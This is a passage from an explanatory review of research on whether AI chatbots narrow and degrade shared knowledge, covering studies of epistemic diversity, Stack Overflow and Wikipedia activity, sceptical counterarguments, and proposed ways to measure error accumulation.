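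Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, makes a related argument without mathematics. A local epistemic threat arises when individuals leave learning and reasoning to a language model. A global epistemic threat arises when, as a result, fewer people in a society can justify what everyone believes. The two reinforce each other, because low standards among many individuals weaken shared knowledge, and low shared standards then influence individuals. Hila also describes a possible remedy, in which stagnation of reliable knowledge gives people a new incentive to work things out for themselves. Hila does not estimate how strong either tendency is.

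None of the four mathematical models includes an AI that adds factual errors of its own. The harms they describe come from missing knowledge, double-counted beliefs and lost effort, so reducing hallucinations would not be enough to prevent them. Because the models leave out errors introduced by AI, they also cannot be used to predict how many false claims will build up in public sources.

### How varied are the answers?

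Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured epistemic diversity, the variety of claims that models make, which is one of the things these theories depend on. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests, such as one for an essay, on each of 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. The models dated from late 2022 to 2025 and included OpenAI models and open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

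Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims that had the same meaning. The researchers then calculated

diversity = exp(−Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>),

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of claims in group *i*. The result is an effective number of different claims. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one of them accounts for 70% of what it writes and the others for 10% each, its diversity is about 2.6.

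Diversity rose from one generation of models to the next in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains for GPT-5 and Gemma 3. This counts against the view that models are steadily narrowing what people can learn. But the top 40 Google results for each topic were more diverse than any model's output, with an average diversity of 3,110 against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers sampled less of the web's variety and could not fully correct for this. Giving models web pages to draw on raised their diversity substantially, but this will help only as long as those pages are not AI-generated too.

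For five of eight countries, the models' claims about topics tied to the country also matched the English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language Wikipedia, and for none was the reverse clearly true. A model's claims can therefore become more diverse overall and still leave out what people in a country write about their own history.

The diversity score does not measure accuracy, so a model that gave a different wrong age for honey each time would score higher than one that always gave the right age. Smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. Wright and colleagues attribute this to larger models memorizing more, but some of the extra variety could be mistakes. The study also compares 200 answers with 40 web pages, whereas most people read one answer or a page or two.

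### Are users' ideas becoming more alike?

Qiu and colleagues looked at whether the ideas people express to chatbots become less varied over time. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at all three dates on which a new model version replaced an old one.

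The timing fits a feedback loop, but a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent training data, and people may have used it for different tasks. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. Even a firm result would show only that the ideas in messages had become less varied, not that users had come to believe anything false.

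### Wikipedia, question sites and science

The clearest sign that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They measured the fall against similar sites and against regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, so a general decline in online forums is unlikely to explain it.

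A fall in questions does not necessarily mean a loss of knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats or company wikis. Some of the missing questions may also have been routine ones already answered on the site. However, people without access to those chats and wikis cannot use or correct the solutions in them.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. With fewer readers, there are fewer chances for someone to notice a mistake, as with the Scots Wikipedia. But researchers would have to check the remaining articles to know whether they contain more errors, because a drop in activity doesn't measure accuracy.

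There is good evidence that AI makes errors about science, but little on whether those errors spread. An exaggerated AI summary like those Peters and Chin-Yee found affects the literature only if a researcher relies on it and reviewers miss the mistake. Qiu and colleagues worry that authors and reviewers who use the same models could entrench the models' biases, and they call for strong demonstrations that this happens. A study could take papers that chatbots are known to misreport and check whether later articles cite them for the exaggerated claim more often than articles published before 2022 did.

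### The case for scepticism

People have predicted the decline of knowledge before. Peterson mentions the debate in Plato's *Phaedrus* over whether reading would harm memory and wisdom, and the twelfth-century Chinese writer Yeh Meng-te, who complained that the spread of books had weakened scholarship and let errors multiply. More recently, many people feared that social media would trap users in echo chambers where they met only their own opinions. Studies have since produced conflicting results, and according to Qiu and colleagues, systematic reviews are inconclusive. The theories about AI could likewise turn out to describe a possible danger that has little effect in practice.

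People also consult many sources, so another source may correct a chatbot's error. In the illustration above, an error has one chance of correction, when the text is new. If ten people read each page and each reader has an independent 10% chance of correcting an error, they will correct 65% of errors, and the long-run share drops from 18% to about 1%.

AI can correct errors too. In the audit of voting information by de la Fuente and colleagues, chatbots refuted about 90% of the false or misleading claims put to them. In the trials by Luettgau and colleagues, people who researched political topics with a chatbot believed false statements less afterward. Software that compares every new article with official sources could raise the correction rate far above what volunteers achieve.

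People may also learn when not to trust the AI. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* describes a simulated population whose members could learn from an AI or copy each other. Easy copying does not necessarily make such a population better off, because copied knowledge goes out of date. The problem disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could override the AI and learn for themselves.

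Kallel and El Louadi make the best case against the economic theory of collapse. The theory's prediction depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured. Studies of customer support and professional writing found that AI made people more productive, and these people may spend the time they save on harder problems and share the solutions. If they did so systematically, the theory's central mechanism would fail.

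These arguments are strongest for popular subjects and obvious errors. Having more readers doesn't help catch a subtle mistake if none of them knows enough to spot it, and few people read the page on a rare disease. People can learn from a failure only if they notice it, and they seldom notice subtle errors. A chatbot that checks articles may also miss the same kinds of errors as the one that wrote them. Still, the sceptics are right that no study has shown AI errors accumulating across a society.

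### Observations that would separate the two views

Both views allow that chatbots make errors and that some of these reach public sources. They differ on what happens next:

| What to measure | If errors accumulate | If society corrects them |
|---|---|---|
| How long AI errors survive in reference works | Longer as AI use grows | No longer than human errors |
| Errors that start in one chatbot | Reappear in articles, then in other chatbots | Disappear as articles and models change |
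| What people do with the time AI saves | Share less in public overall | Share as much, on other sites or harder problems |
| Variety of claims on the web | Falls towards that of AI answers | Stays the same or rises |

Without planting errors themselves, researchers can study how long errors survive on Wikipedia, because it keeps every past version of its articles. They could collect errors that a chatbot is known to make, find the revision that added each one to an article, and measure how long it lasted. They would have to compare these with human errors on pages with similar traffic, because errors last longer on pages with few readers. To find out whether a chatbot spread an error, they would also need to check that the chatbot and the article had not both copied it from the same older page.

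Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbot answers for randomly chosen users. Such an experiment could show how an error in an answer affects what people believe and write, but not what happens after the error has reached everyone.

The most direct test would be for specialists to check a random sample of claims from reference works every year. In the illustration where a tenth of errors are corrected, the error share rises from 2% to 3.5% in ten periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the specialists would need to check about 1,900 claims in each of the two years compared. They should draw many of the claims from little-read pages, where the two views differ most.
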